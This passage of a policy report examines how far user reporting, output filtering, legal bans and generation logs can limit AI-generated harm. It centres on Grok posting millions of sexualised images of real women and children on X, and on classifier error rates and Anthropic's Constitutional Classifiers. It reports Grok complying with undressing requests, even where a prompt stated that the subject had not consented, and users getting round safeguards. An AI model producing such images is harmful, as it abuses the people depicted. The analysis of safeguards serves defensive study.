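If a platform removes a post after 48 hours and attention halves every 24 hours, two half-lives have passed, and the removal prevents 25% of the views. If attention halves every 120 hours, the removal prevents about 76%. If the depicted person also needed 24 hours to discover the post before the platform's 48 hours began, T is 72 hours, and the figure for the post with the 24-hour half-life falls from 25% to 12.5%. With the same half-life, removing the classmate's picture, which stayed up for 120 hours, would prevent about 3%.

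In this model, an hour's delay in discovering the picture reduces what a report can prevent by as much as an hour's delay in review. A platform that cuts its review time from 48 hours to 24 helps the classmate as much as a friend who tells her about the picture a day earlier.

A post also tends to collect views before anyone reports it, because somebody has to see it first. Suppose a post would draw 1,000 views if it stayed up, and one in 500 viewers would report it. There is an even chance that nobody has reported it by the 346th view, which comes about 15 hours after posting if attention halves every 24 hours. If the first report comes then and the platform takes 48 hours to remove the post, the removal prevents about 16% of the views, compared with 65% for an instant removal.

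Schneider and Rizoiu (2023), in *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, cite measured half-lives ranging from 24 minutes on Twitter (now X) to 3.75 months on Pinterest. The table applies the formula to the five platforms with the shortest half-lives.

| Platform | Half-life | Views prevented by removal after 1 hour | After 48 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 24 minutes | 18% | Practically none | Practically none |
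| Facebook | 105 minutes | 67% | Practically none | Practically none |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 97% | 19% | 8% |
| LinkedIn | 24 hours | 97% | 25% | 12.5% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | Over 99% | 85% | 79% |

These half-lives are from 2023 and describe posts in general. A sexual fake shared within one school could circulate for a longer or shorter time.

### What more detailed models find

Schneider and Rizoiu's own estimate is less bleak for fast platforms. They modelled about 758,000 Twitter posts from the second half of 2022 that used either of two hashtags linked to harmful content, one calling climate change a scam and the other about American nationalism. In their model, each post can prompt further posts, which can prompt others. If a post directly prompts n others on average, and n is below 1, a chain averages 1/(1 − n) posts, counting the first.

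For the climate hashtag, n was typically 0.75, which gives a chain of four posts. If the platform removes every harmful post 24 hours after it appears, each prompts only about 0.65 others, and the chain shrinks to about 2.8 posts. Schneider and Rizoiu estimate that this reduces harm by 29%. For the nationalist hashtag, where n was only 0.44, the same policy reduces harm by 13%, and the platform would have to remove posts within 2.2 hours to prevent even 20%.

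The typical half-lives for the two hashtags were about 7 and 14 minutes, so by the simple formula, removing a post after a day would achieve nothing. The study's estimates are higher partly because attention in its model fades quickly at first and then much more slowly. By its equations, roughly 14% of the direct responses to a climate post, and 19% of those to a nationalist one, come after the first day. Removing a post also prevents everything those later responses would have led to, which helps most in long chains.

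But the 24 hours in these calculations start at posting, not at the report. The model also assumes that the platform removes every harmful follow-up 24 hours after it appears, so somebody would have to find each one immediately. The 13% and 29% are therefore optimistic for a system that acts only on user reports.

Removing a false story earlier prevents far more posts about it. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* simulated misinformation around the 2020 American election. In the simulation, removing everything about a false story after 30 minutes cut the number of posts by 93.8%, compared with 55.6% after four hours. The paper describes these estimates as generous, because the platform would have to detect the story, check it and remove every matching post in that time.

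Truong and colleagues simulated illegal content spreading among about 10,000 Twitter accounts. When removal took less than nine hours on average, it cut the spread by about 95% or more. Removal after an average of one day cut views and the number of people reached by only about 60%, and removal after an average of more than 46 days made no noticeable difference to the amount of illegal content in circulation.

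Sixty per cent is still much better than Schneider and Rizoiu's figures for the same delay. The models differ in several ways, but one reason for the gap is probably that removal times in the simulation vary around their average. With an average of one day, about four in ten posts disappear within 12 hours, and those early removals account for most of the benefit.

### How long removal takes in practice

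The same problem affects real averages. NCMEC sends notices to companies that host sexual images of children. It says that it sent more than 172,000 notices in 2025 and that companies took an average of 2.6 days to remove the material. That average is presumably measured from the notice, so it leaves out the time it took for somebody to find the material and for NCMEC's staff to review it.

If attention halves every 24 hours and every removal takes exactly 2.6 days, the removals prevent about 16% of views. If half take five hours and half take five days, the average is the same, but the removals prevent about 45% of views. A company that wants to reduce harm should therefore publish the spread of its removal times as well as the average.

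On 15 May, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), accepted X's commitment to review suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours of a report on average, and at least 85% of it within 48 hours. Both targets apply over three months, and only to reports made through X's British form for illegal content. X could meet them by reviewing 85% of reports in six hours and the rest in five days, since the average would be about 23 hours.

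X's promise also covers only the review of reports, not the removal of content. In October, X's first quarterly report showed that it had met the targets, but Ofcom still had serious concerns about how effectively X removed illegal hate and terror content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). A complaint that a reviewer reads within a few hours and wrongly rejects still counts towards the target.

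Delays look much longer when measured from the time of posting. Truong and colleagues analysed about 513,000 removals of illegal content that five platforms reported to a European Union database for 2024. They estimated average delays ranging from 6 days on TikTok to 286 days on YouTube.

| Content | Clock starts at | Average time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child exploitation material, 2025 | NCMEC's notice, presumably | 2.6 days to removal | NCMEC |
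| Hate and terror content on X in Britain, 2026 | User's report | 24 hours to review (target) | Ofcom |
| Illegal content on TikTok, 2024 | Posting | 6 days to removal | Truong and colleagues |
| Illegal content on Facebook, 2024 | Posting | 31 days to removal | Truong and colleagues |
| Illegal content on Instagram, 2024 | Posting | 87 days to removal | Truong and colleagues |
| Illegal content on Snapchat, 2024 | Posting | 136 days to removal | Truong and colleagues |
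| Illegal content on YouTube, 2024 | Posting | 286 days to removal | Truong and colleagues |

The ranking of platforms is not very informative, because about 92% of YouTube's removals concerned copyright, and an old film clip may stay up for years before the owner notices. The figures for particular kinds of content are more useful. TikTok took about 6 days to remove non-consensual intimate images. For content that endangered children, the delay was about 1 day on TikTok and 88 days on YouTube. Even these numbers are rough, because platforms supplied the data themselves and label very little of what they remove as illegal. The researchers left out X because its data looked suspicious.

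Most of the delay seems to come before anyone complains. Truong and colleagues note that most platforms report a median of less than 24 hours from notice to action, while the same companies' content typically stays up for weeks or months. The figures don't cover exactly the same cases, and a median doesn't show the slowest ones, but slow review can't easily explain a gap that wide. Stricter deadlines for acting on reports would not reduce most of the delay.

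### Where the half-life model fails

The formula underestimates how much late removal prevents when people search for content long after it has stopped spreading. Suppose a fake nude draws 1,000 views in an initial burst that halves every 24 hours, and then two views a day for five years from people who look up the woman's name. Removal after 48 hours prevents about 84% of these views, and removal after a month still prevents about 77%. The formula alone would give 25% after 48 hours and practically nothing after a month. The woman has good reason to report an old picture, especially if the people who search for her name are employers or new acquaintances.

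Copies reduce the share of views that a removal prevents, because taking down one post leaves the others up. If half of the remaining views would come through copies that the platform doesn't find, a removal that would otherwise prevent 25% of views prevents only 12.5%. Copies may also outlast the original and start new bursts of attention, which a single half-life cannot describe. NCMEC has seen images of a single child circulate for 20 years.

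The formula is least useful when the first viewing does all the harm. A blackmailer can send a fake nude to the person it depicts and threaten to publish it. At that point there is no post to remove. In financial sextortion, which is blackmail over sexual images, offenders often demand money as soon as a teenage boy has sent them a picture, according to NCMEC. It received an average of 137 reports of financial sextortion a day in 2025 and knows of at least three dozen American boys who killed themselves after such blackmail. Many of these cases involve real pictures, but someone with an AI tool needs only an ordinary photograph to make the same threat.

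A chatbot's answer in a private conversation may have only one reader, who has already seen it by the time a report is possible. If the answer gives a user workable instructions for making a poison, he can copy them before anyone reviews a report. If it encourages a suicidal user to act, she has read it within seconds. A report may lead the provider to change the model and protect other people, but removing the answer in these cases would not prevent any further views.

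### The Grok episode

Posts on X have short half-lives, and Grok could produce new images there faster than anyone could report them. According to *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026), making a sexual fake once meant finding a tool, uploading a picture, generating the image in private and then posting it somewhere. On X, a user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Because Grok published the image as soon as it generated it, there was no time to report it before it reached an audience.

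In other respects, this should have been one of the easier cases for user reporting. The images were public, the women depicted could often see them, and one company controlled both the model and the platform.

Elon Musk announced Grok's image-editing feature on 24 December 2025, according to *Live Coverage* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and campaign group, starts its count on 29 December, perhaps because many users got the feature only then. Requests to undress women and girls rose sharply around the same time. On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days starting that day, Grok posted over 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

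CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. About 65% were sexualised, which gives an estimated total of 3,002,712 sexualised images. Over those 11 days, that is about 190 a minute. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* gives the same rate. Some accounts of the later lawsuits wrongly give the period as eight days. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, the true number could plausibly be from 19,000 to 28,000.

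Not all three million images were abusive. CCDH's count included images of people in underwear or swimwear, and without the prompts and original pictures it couldn't tell whether an image showed a real person who had objected, or whether the original was already sexualised. Conger and colleagues used a narrower method and estimated at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. If only one in ten of those showed someone who hadn't consented, that would still be 180,000 images in little over a week.

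On 2 January, Grok publicly answered a complaint by saying "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The reply directed formal reports to the FBI or NCMEC's CyberTipline, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok is generating sexualized images of real women on X*. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quotes the same statement. Because a chatbot wrote the reply, it isn't evidence that anyone at xAI had read the complaint. Neither the FBI nor NCMEC could have changed the model, and the CyberTipline is for reports of child exploitation, so it would have been little use to adult victims.

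Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, had a million followers on X and was better placed than most users to get a response. She says she reported sexualised images of herself, including one that Grok had made from a photograph of her at 14, and that X first answered that the images didn't violate its policies. According to Newsday, she says the company then promised not to let anyone use or alter images of her without her consent, but more kept appearing. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk's xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports her claim that she asked X publicly and privately to remove the images, without success. No court has established whether her claims are true.

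By then, the scale of the problem was public knowledge. On 5 January, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing. Ofcom urgently contacted X the same day, and India had demanded action three days earlier.

X limited image generation on the platform to paying users on 8 January, or 9 January by some accounts, about two weeks after Musk's announcement, and the number of images fell sharply. On 14 January X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, but Grok still produced some afterwards, partly through its separate app and website. Nobody outside the company can tell how much user reports contributed to either decision, because governments, journalists and campaigners were also pressing X.

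Handling complaints faster could have done little about the number of sexualised images Grok was producing. Even if the Take It Down Act's removal duty had applied before May, X would have had 48 hours to answer a single complaint, and at 190 images a minute Grok could have produced about 547,000 more in that time. X might have had enough people to review everything. Schneider and Rizoiu cite estimates that a moderator handles 600 to 800 complaints a day and that Twitter had 1,500 moderators in 2020. At that pace, between 340 and 460 people could have reviewed the roughly 274,000 sexualised images Grok made each day. But a picture reaches half its audience within 24 minutes, so by the time someone reviews it a day later, almost everyone who would see it already has.

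Removal was also incomplete. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X, at least a week after Grok had posted them. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, images remained accessible through their direct web addresses after X had removed the posts. Someone who had saved an address could still open or share the image, while the person who had reported it would probably think it was gone.

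### The lawsuits that followed

St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January 2026. The company countersued in Texas the same day, claiming that its user agreement required her to sue there. On 23 January other plaintiffs filed a class action in California accusing xAI of failing to put in safeguards against such images, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

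Two more plaintiffs joined the three Tennessee teenagers' lawsuit in July, and the suit now also names Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. One of the new plaintiffs, a minor, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make more than 7,000 abusive images from a photograph of her at age 11 and that they were then shared online (SC Media's *Class-action lawsuit against X.ai’s Grok tool expands with new plaintiffs alleging CSAM* (2026)). If that is true, she could not realistically get the images removed by reporting them one at a time. Chen (2026), in *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM*, reports that another woman joined in August over images made from her childhood photos.

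xAI blames users. In July it sued a man who it says used Grok to generate sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). By November it had brought at least three such cases, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). A lawsuit may deter other users, but it comes long after the images have spread.

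On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns X and the former xAI. In *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), the Oregon Department of Justice accuses the companies of promoting X and Grok as safe while failing to prevent sexual images of people who hadn't consented. Virginia alleges that they removed standard safeguards to attract users, and argues that restricting the feature to subscribers merely made the abuse profitable. According to Harrison Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026), SpaceX's AI subsidiary replied that people had deliberately worked around its protections and that it "acted promptly" to tighten them.

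Both states rely on consumer protection law, so their cases depend largely on what the companies told the public about their safeguards. They seek penalties and court orders against the practices they describe. Such an order could force a change to the image tool itself, but both cases were still unresolved on 2 December (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*), eleven months after the flood of images began.

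## Blocking harmful outputs before they are delivered

A court order that changed Grok's image tool could stop harmful pictures before anyone had to find or report them. Ex ante filtering also blocks outputs before they are delivered, in both private and public sessions, and can catch a far larger share of harmful outputs than user reports do. But it also blocks harmless outputs by mistake, and it cannot directly detect whether the person in a picture agreed to it.

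### Where a provider can step in

A provider can act at four points. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which bans some AI tools for making intimate images, gives examples of safeguards at all four.

Before training, the provider can remove abusive images from the data, or remove all nudity. Hash matching finds known abusive images, and a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, looks for new ones. Amazon's search of its training data, mentioned earlier, was one such check. Cleaning the data makes a model worse at producing abusive images, but the model may still be able to produce them by combining things it learned separately. Cleaning also does nothing about the photograph that the boy in the earlier example uploads, because his classmate's face was probably never in the training data.

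The provider can train the model to refuse harmful requests. The training data include examples of requests the model should decline, paired with suitable refusals, which make it more likely to refuse similar requests. The model can draw on the whole conversation, so it may refuse to produce an "artistic portrait" of a girl whom the user described as a classmate ten messages earlier. But even after training, a model will sometimes comply with a request that it usually declines.

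Separate software can also check the prompt and any uploaded photograph before the model generates anything. It might detect that the photograph shows a real person and that the user is asking the model to remove her clothes. Blocking the request at this point saves the provider the cost of generating a picture.

Finally, the provider can check the output. It can hold back a finished picture until a check has compared it with the uploaded one, which can detect that the girl is now wearing less. Text is harder to block because chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, so the user has already been shown the first paragraph by the time the complete answer can be checked.

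Some people will look for ways around all of these safeguards, and some will succeed.

| Safeguard | What it can take into account | What it has no access to |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | Everything the model learns from | What users will later upload or ask for |
| Training the model to refuse | The request and the conversation so far | Whether the user is telling the truth |
| Checking the prompt and photograph | Every request, including private ones | What the model is about to produce |
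| Checking the output | The finished output, alongside the request | Whether the depicted person agreed, or whether a claim is true |
| Report from the depicted person | Whether she agreed, who probably did it and what it has done to her | Any output she hasn't come across |

False claims about people are difficult to filter because the information needed to check them is outside the conversation. An output check could have detected that ChatGPT was accusing Arve Hjalmar Holmen of murdering his children, but it couldn't have established that the accusation was false without searching court records or news reports. A provider could block every accusation against a private person, but that would also block accurate answers about convicted murderers. Checks that examine one answer at a time would also miss the biased salary advice described earlier.

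### How a filter's mistakes add up

In the running example, a provider's model produces 10 million outputs, of which 10,000 are harmful. Suppose its prompt check stops 80% of the harmful ones, and its output check stops 75% of the 2,000 that remain. Then 500 reach a user, so the two checks together have a sensitivity of 95%. At the reporting rates discussed earlier, user reports would lead to action on between 23 and 144 of the same 10,000. The provider has to measure the 75% on outputs that the prompt check missed, because those are likely to be harder to catch.

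False positives accumulate too. If each check wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless outputs, the filter as a whole wrongly blocks about 1%, or 99,900 of 9,990,000. Only about 9% of the filter's blocks are correct, even though it correctly classifies 95% of harmful outputs and 99% of harmless ones, because harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1.

| False positive rate | Harmful outputs blocked | Harmless outputs blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
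|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 999 | 90.5% |

The harm from false positives depends on what happens after a block. A user whose harmless request is blocked can reword it and try again, and blocking ten such requests may be justified if it prevents one fake nude. If the provider also suspended the account after every block, more than nine in ten suspensions would be wrong. Even with a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half would be wrong.

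A classifier usually gives each output a score, and the provider chooses the score at which to block. A stricter setting catches more harmful outputs, but the last few tend to be the hardest to catch without blocking many harmless ones. Suppose that 10,000 of 10 million outputs are harmful, and that one setting catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the harmless outputs, while a stricter one catches 95% and wrongly blocks 1%. The stricter setting blocks 500 more harmful outputs and 89,910 more harmless ones, or about 180 harmless outputs for each additional harmful one. A provider might reasonably accept that ratio when blocking sexual images of children, but not when blocking crude jokes.

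### What Anthropic's classifiers achieved

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes text filters that Anthropic trained on examples generated from a written set of rules, or "constitution." On a random sample of 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Claude, the filters increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 conversations, so given sampling error, the true increase could be anywhere from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points. In automated tests, the filters also held up against a varied set of attacks, including kinds that were not in their training data.

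Some of the 19 refusals may have been correct. If all of them were mistakes, and the same rate applied to the running example, the filter would block about 38,000 harmless outputs. If it also caught 95% of harmful outputs, one in five of its blocks would be correct. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, the same increase would mean 380,000 more refusals a day.

The classifiers also added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, even after Anthropic based them on a smaller version of Claude to save money. A provider that spends $100 million a year running its model would pay almost $24 million more. That gives providers a strong incentive to filter less, or to filter only some of their products.

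The successor system reduces this overhead by using little computation to check most conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs. The oldest uses one classifier for prompts and another for answers. A newer design uses a single classifier that reads both together, which helps when an answer is harmful only in light of the prompt. A third adds a second stage. The fourth, meant for everyday use, starts with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that uses numbers the model has already calculated while processing the conversation. Its second stage combines the probe with a separate classifier.

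Invented numbers can illustrate why two stages help. Suppose the first check uses 1% as much compute as the thorough one, and sends the thorough check 98% of harmful conversations and 5% of harmless ones. The thorough check then blocks 97% of the harmful conversations it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. Together, the two checks block about 95% of harmful conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones, using about 6% of the compute needed to check everything thoroughly. The weakness is that the thorough check can't catch harmful conversations that the first check misses.

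The everyday version was the cheapest to run and the most robust of the four designs, and the paper describes its refusal rate as acceptable. Anthropic measured refusals in each system's first week with real users. It measured robustness by counting the serious weaknesses testers found per thousand queries, because some rounds of testing used many more queries than others.

That count shows how well a filter resists people trying to beat it, but not what share of harmful outputs it blocks in ordinary use. That share is much harder to measure because someone has to look for the harmful outputs the filter missed. In the running example, 500 harmful outputs remain among nearly 9.9 million delivered outputs, so reviewers would have to read about 20,000 randomly chosen ones, on average, to find one that is harmful.

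### Consent does not show in a picture

A filter can classify instructions for making a poison from the text alone, because they are dangerous whoever asks for them. But a nude picture of an adult may be lawful or abusive depending on whether she agreed to it. If a performer uploaded a photograph of herself and asked for a more revealing version, and her former partner uploaded the same photograph with the same prompt, the two outputs could be identical.

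A provider could ask for proof of consent. The European Union expects tools intended to make intimate images of real people to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. For example, the depicted person might have to show identification and take a selfie. She would be giving her name and face to a company that makes sexual images, and she might well hesitate to do that after the Secret Desires leak. Most general-purpose providers would probably find it easier to refuse all sexual edits of real people.

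X promised something close to that in January, two days after Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into the company. Fontana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology collected about two million public Grok conversations on X between 19 February and 27 March. Grok generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the researchers could analyse 50,041 of those.

The researchers used Qwen3.5, a model that can interpret text and images, to look for conversations in which a user had asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had complied. It flagged 2,643. One annotator then reviewed every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations searched. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding those 57 lowers the share to 2.94%.

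The fall from CCDH's 65% in early January to the Delft study's 3% doesn't measure how well X's restrictions worked, because CCDH counted all sexualised images and the Delft study counted only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. The problem also didn't fade during the Delft study. The daily rate was in the low single digits on most days, above 4% on several, and slightly above 6% on one.

The real share could be higher than 3%. The researchers couldn't retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, and X may have removed some of those for breaking its rules. Their software may also have missed cases. To test it, three researchers labelled 200 conversations, half of which it had flagged, and found that it had caught over 98% of the abusive requests in that sample. But flagged conversations were far more common in the sample than in the full data. The result seems to correspond to about one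 miss among the 100 unflagged conversations. At that rate, about 470 of the 47,398 conversations that the software passed would contain abusive requests, and the true share would be about 4%. One miss is a very weak basis for an estimate, but the calculation shows that a detector can catch nearly all the abuse in a balanced sample and still miss a substantial part of it in the full data.

#### Small edits

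Many users asked for changes that a filter could easily take for ordinary photo editing.

| What the user asked for | Share of the 1,526 conversations |
|---|---|
| More revealing clothing or more exposed skin | 60.4% |
| A sexualised outfit | 54.1% |
| Removal of clothing or more nudity | 42.2% |
| A particular costume | 28.4% |
| Visual effects, props or extra people | 25.5% |
| A different pose or camera angle | 20.2% |
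| A different or more transparent fabric | 14.7% |

Three quarters of the conversations combined at least two categories. Even a filter that caught every request in the nudity category would have missed more than half of the conversations. Some requests could also be legitimate, such as a fashion retailer asking for a shorter hem or a photographer asking for a different angle. Fontana and colleagues argue that safeguards need to consider the original picture, any reference pictures, the requested edit and the combined effect. The same reasoning led Anthropic to check questions and answers together.

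People also disagree about which outputs count as harmful. When the three researchers independently labelled their 200 conversations, their agreement was about 0.73, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They differed over whether a picture showed a real person, whether the person before and after the edit was the same, and whether the result was intimate. A filter that matched one researcher's labels exactly would still have misclassified some conversations according to the others.

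They couldn't verify consent either. They relied on whether users wrote about themselves or about someone else, but a user can lie, and someone may have permission to edit a friend's picture. As a rough guide, 1,469 requests were about other people and 57 were from users who claimed to be the person depicted, a ratio of about 26 to 1. This supports blocking sexual edits of real people by default. The ratio might be lower in a private app, where people are presumably more willing to request such pictures of themselves.

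When abuse is more common, a larger share of a filter's blocks are also correct. Applied to these 50,041 conversations, a filter with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate would stop about 1,450 of the abusive ones and 485 of the others. Three quarters of its blocks would be correct, compared with 9% in the running example. Of the conversations that the researchers' own software flagged, 58% turned out to be abusive.

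About 86% of the conversations targeted one person, and about 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women or girls. The software classified 22.7% as private individuals, though its classifications of people's public roles were right only about half the time. The requests came from 839 users. A fifth of them asked more than once and accounted for 56.2% of cases, and the nine most active users accounted for 20.3%. A filter that evaluates each request without considering the user's earlier requests ignores this pattern.

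Not all of Grok's failures can be explained by the difficulty of knowing whether a person consented. In October, The News International cited a Reuters report of investigative findings that Grok still generated sexualised images of people when users explicitly said that the subjects had not consented. In those cases the prompt stated the lack of consent, and a check on prompts could have used that information. Ofcom has not yet decided whether X broke the law. On 14 October it said that its investigation had reached the stage of making that decision and would concentrate on illegal content and on how X deals with reports and complaints.

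### What over-blocking costs

Nudity has many lawful uses. A surgeon may want to show a patient the likely result of a breast reconstruction, and an art student may want to study how a painter posed a model. The EU's ban allows medical simulations and mammograms, apps that let people try on clothes, and artistic nudes that don't realistically show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. A provider that wants to permit these uses needs a filter that can recognise them. Blocking all nudity is simpler, and a regulator is far more likely to punish a provider for producing one abusive picture than for blocking many lawful ones.

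Over-blocking can also endanger someone's health. A person who asks a chatbot how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous may be planning an overdose, or may have just found a toddler with an open packet. Refusing to answer could protect the person in the first case but delay help for the toddler in the second. A better response might give emergency advice without anything that would help with an overdose, but a filter that can only allow or block an answer can't produce that response.

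Blocking can also deprive users of fiction and image tools of harmless content. Gao and colleagues found examples in complaints about moderation, including fantasy violence and the word "headshot" used to mean a portrait. Political satire is also at risk, because a cartoon of a prime minister in prison and a fake news photograph of his arrest may come from similar prompts. A provider worried about election fakes might block both.

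An overall false positive rate can hide differences between groups of users. Suppose that 10,000 of the 9,990,000 harmless outputs are for nurses and doctors, and that the filter blocks 30% of those but only 0.07% of the rest. Its overall false positive rate is still 0.1%. Most users would hardly ever notice the filter, but the medical staff would probably stop using the tool. Providers should therefore publish separate rates for medicine, art, sex education and other subjects where false positives are likely.

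People whose work involves sex are already familiar with overly broad removal on host platforms. According to IBTimes UK's *Sex Workers Blast UK Government's 'Diabolical' New Porn Ban* (2026), sex workers and adult creators fear that new British restrictions could criminalise consensual material, after platforms removed large amounts of content and tightened their reviews. AI providers have a similar incentive to block more than the law requires, although these platforms were moderating posts rather than model outputs.

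A user knows immediately when a filter wrongly blocks a request, but a woman in a fake picture that gets through may never find out. That difference justifies accepting a fair number of mistaken blocks to prevent serious abuse, if users have a quick way to challenge them. Few of the policies that Gao and colleagues read described one.

### Bans on nudify tools

In Britain, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, has a section called *Purported intimate image generators* that makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator" of fake intimate images. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes the offence as covering tools that "can generate" such images or help to. Read literally, that would include almost any capable image model, but under the Act's wording, the offence seems to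 depend more on what a tool is for.

Offences in British acts often take effect some time after Royal Assent. The Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, its police guidance on the new offences in the Crime and Policing Act 2026, on 15 October 2026. The Act also creates an offence for generators of child sexual abuse images. This offence covers possession as well as supply and has a maximum sentence of five years, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

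Britain has also made users liable. A law that Parliament passed in 2025 makes it a crime to create a fake intimate image of someone without consent, or to ask for one. The government brought that offence into force only after the Grok controversy, according to the law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). The boy in the earlier example could commit an offence in Britain even if he never shared the picture.

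The European Union adopted its ban on 8 July 2026, and it has applied since 2 December. The new provisions, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), cover child sexual abuse material and realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity made without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the rules if its system is intended to make such material, or if the system foreseeably and repeatably does so and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

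This second condition effectively makes filtering a legal duty for general-purpose image tools. The safeguards must reliably prevent such outputs. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that people report, but it can't rely on user reports alone. The regulation measures adequacy against the state of the art and requires safeguards that demonstrably prevent these outputs or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. It sets no minimum sensitivity, so a provider whose filter catches 95% of harmful requests can't be sure that this is enough.

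For adults, the ban covers less than the abuse in the Delft study. It excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. An image in which Grok puts a woman in a bikini or a suggestive costume without her consent may well be legal under this provision, even if she finds it humiliating. Many of the January images would probably have been outside the ban for the same reason.

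Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A nudify site with a turnover of €1 million would therefore risk at most €70,000, which might not deter a profitable business.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* quotes Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen as saying that removing content after the harm is done is "not nearly enough". On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. It also published draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

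One day into the EU's ban on AI nudification, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). That is too soon to judge the ban, which national authorities and the EU's AI Office have only just begun to enforce. The Commission has set up an online complaint tool for systems within the AI Office's remit, so action against an illegal generator may still begin with someone filing a report.

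## Keeping records of what a model generates

The filter in the running example stops 95% of harmful outputs and lets the other 500 through. The provider can't take those back, but if it keeps a generation log, it can find them later, identify the users who requested them and stop those users from making more. A log also covers private sessions, where only the user could file a report.

### What a log holds

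Providers differ in what they store and for how long. A log that is good enough for an investigation would contain roughly the following.

| Entry | What the provider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Account, payment details and network address | Connect an output to a person, or two accounts to each other |
| Time | Put events in order and check them against a complaint |
| Prompt and uploaded files | Find out how the user got past the safeguards |
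| Output, or a fingerprint of it | Match a picture or text that someone has found |
| Model version | Check whether a later version has the same fault |
| Filter scores | Find similar outputs that the filter only just let through |

Suppose the classmate's school sends the picture the boy made to the company whose app he used. The company computes the picture's fingerprint and finds a match in its log, along with the boy's account, his prompt and the photograph he uploaded. It can then look for other pictures of the same girl, and might find 49 that nobody has reported.

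The company can also search for similar cases on other accounts. Suppose its filter blocks pictures that score 0.70 or more, and the boy's picture scored 0.62. The company could retrieve every picture from the past month that scored between 0.55 and 0.70 and was generated from a photograph of a real person. If there were 20,000 of these and each reviewer could check 700 a day, four reviewers would finish in just over seven working days.

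False claims about people are another reason to search a model's past outputs. Arve Hjalmar Holmen couldn't find out how many strangers had read ChatGPT's false story that he had murdered his children. OpenAI could have searched ChatGPT's past answers for his name if it had kept them.

### Matching a text to its source

An ordinary search of a log easily finds copied text but can miss reworded text, because it looks for the same words. Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed searching by meaning instead. Software converts each stored output into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the text being checked in the same way, finds the closest stored output, and reports a match if the two are similar enough.

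The researchers wanted to know whether a model had written a text. If the log also records accounts, a match can identify the account that requested it. They tested the method on 15 million stored outputs. It recognised between 80% and 97% of reworded outputs, depending on the setting, and wrongly matched 1% of texts written by people.

Repeated paraphrasing weakens the method. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites a result in which five successive rounds of automatic paraphrasing reduced detection accuracy by 75%. That figure may overstate the problem, because after five rounds the text may no longer mean the same thing, in which case failing to match it would be correct. The survey also notes that only the model's owner can use this defence, since nobody else has the stored outputs. A woman who finds a defamatory article about herself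 would have to ask each provider in turn.

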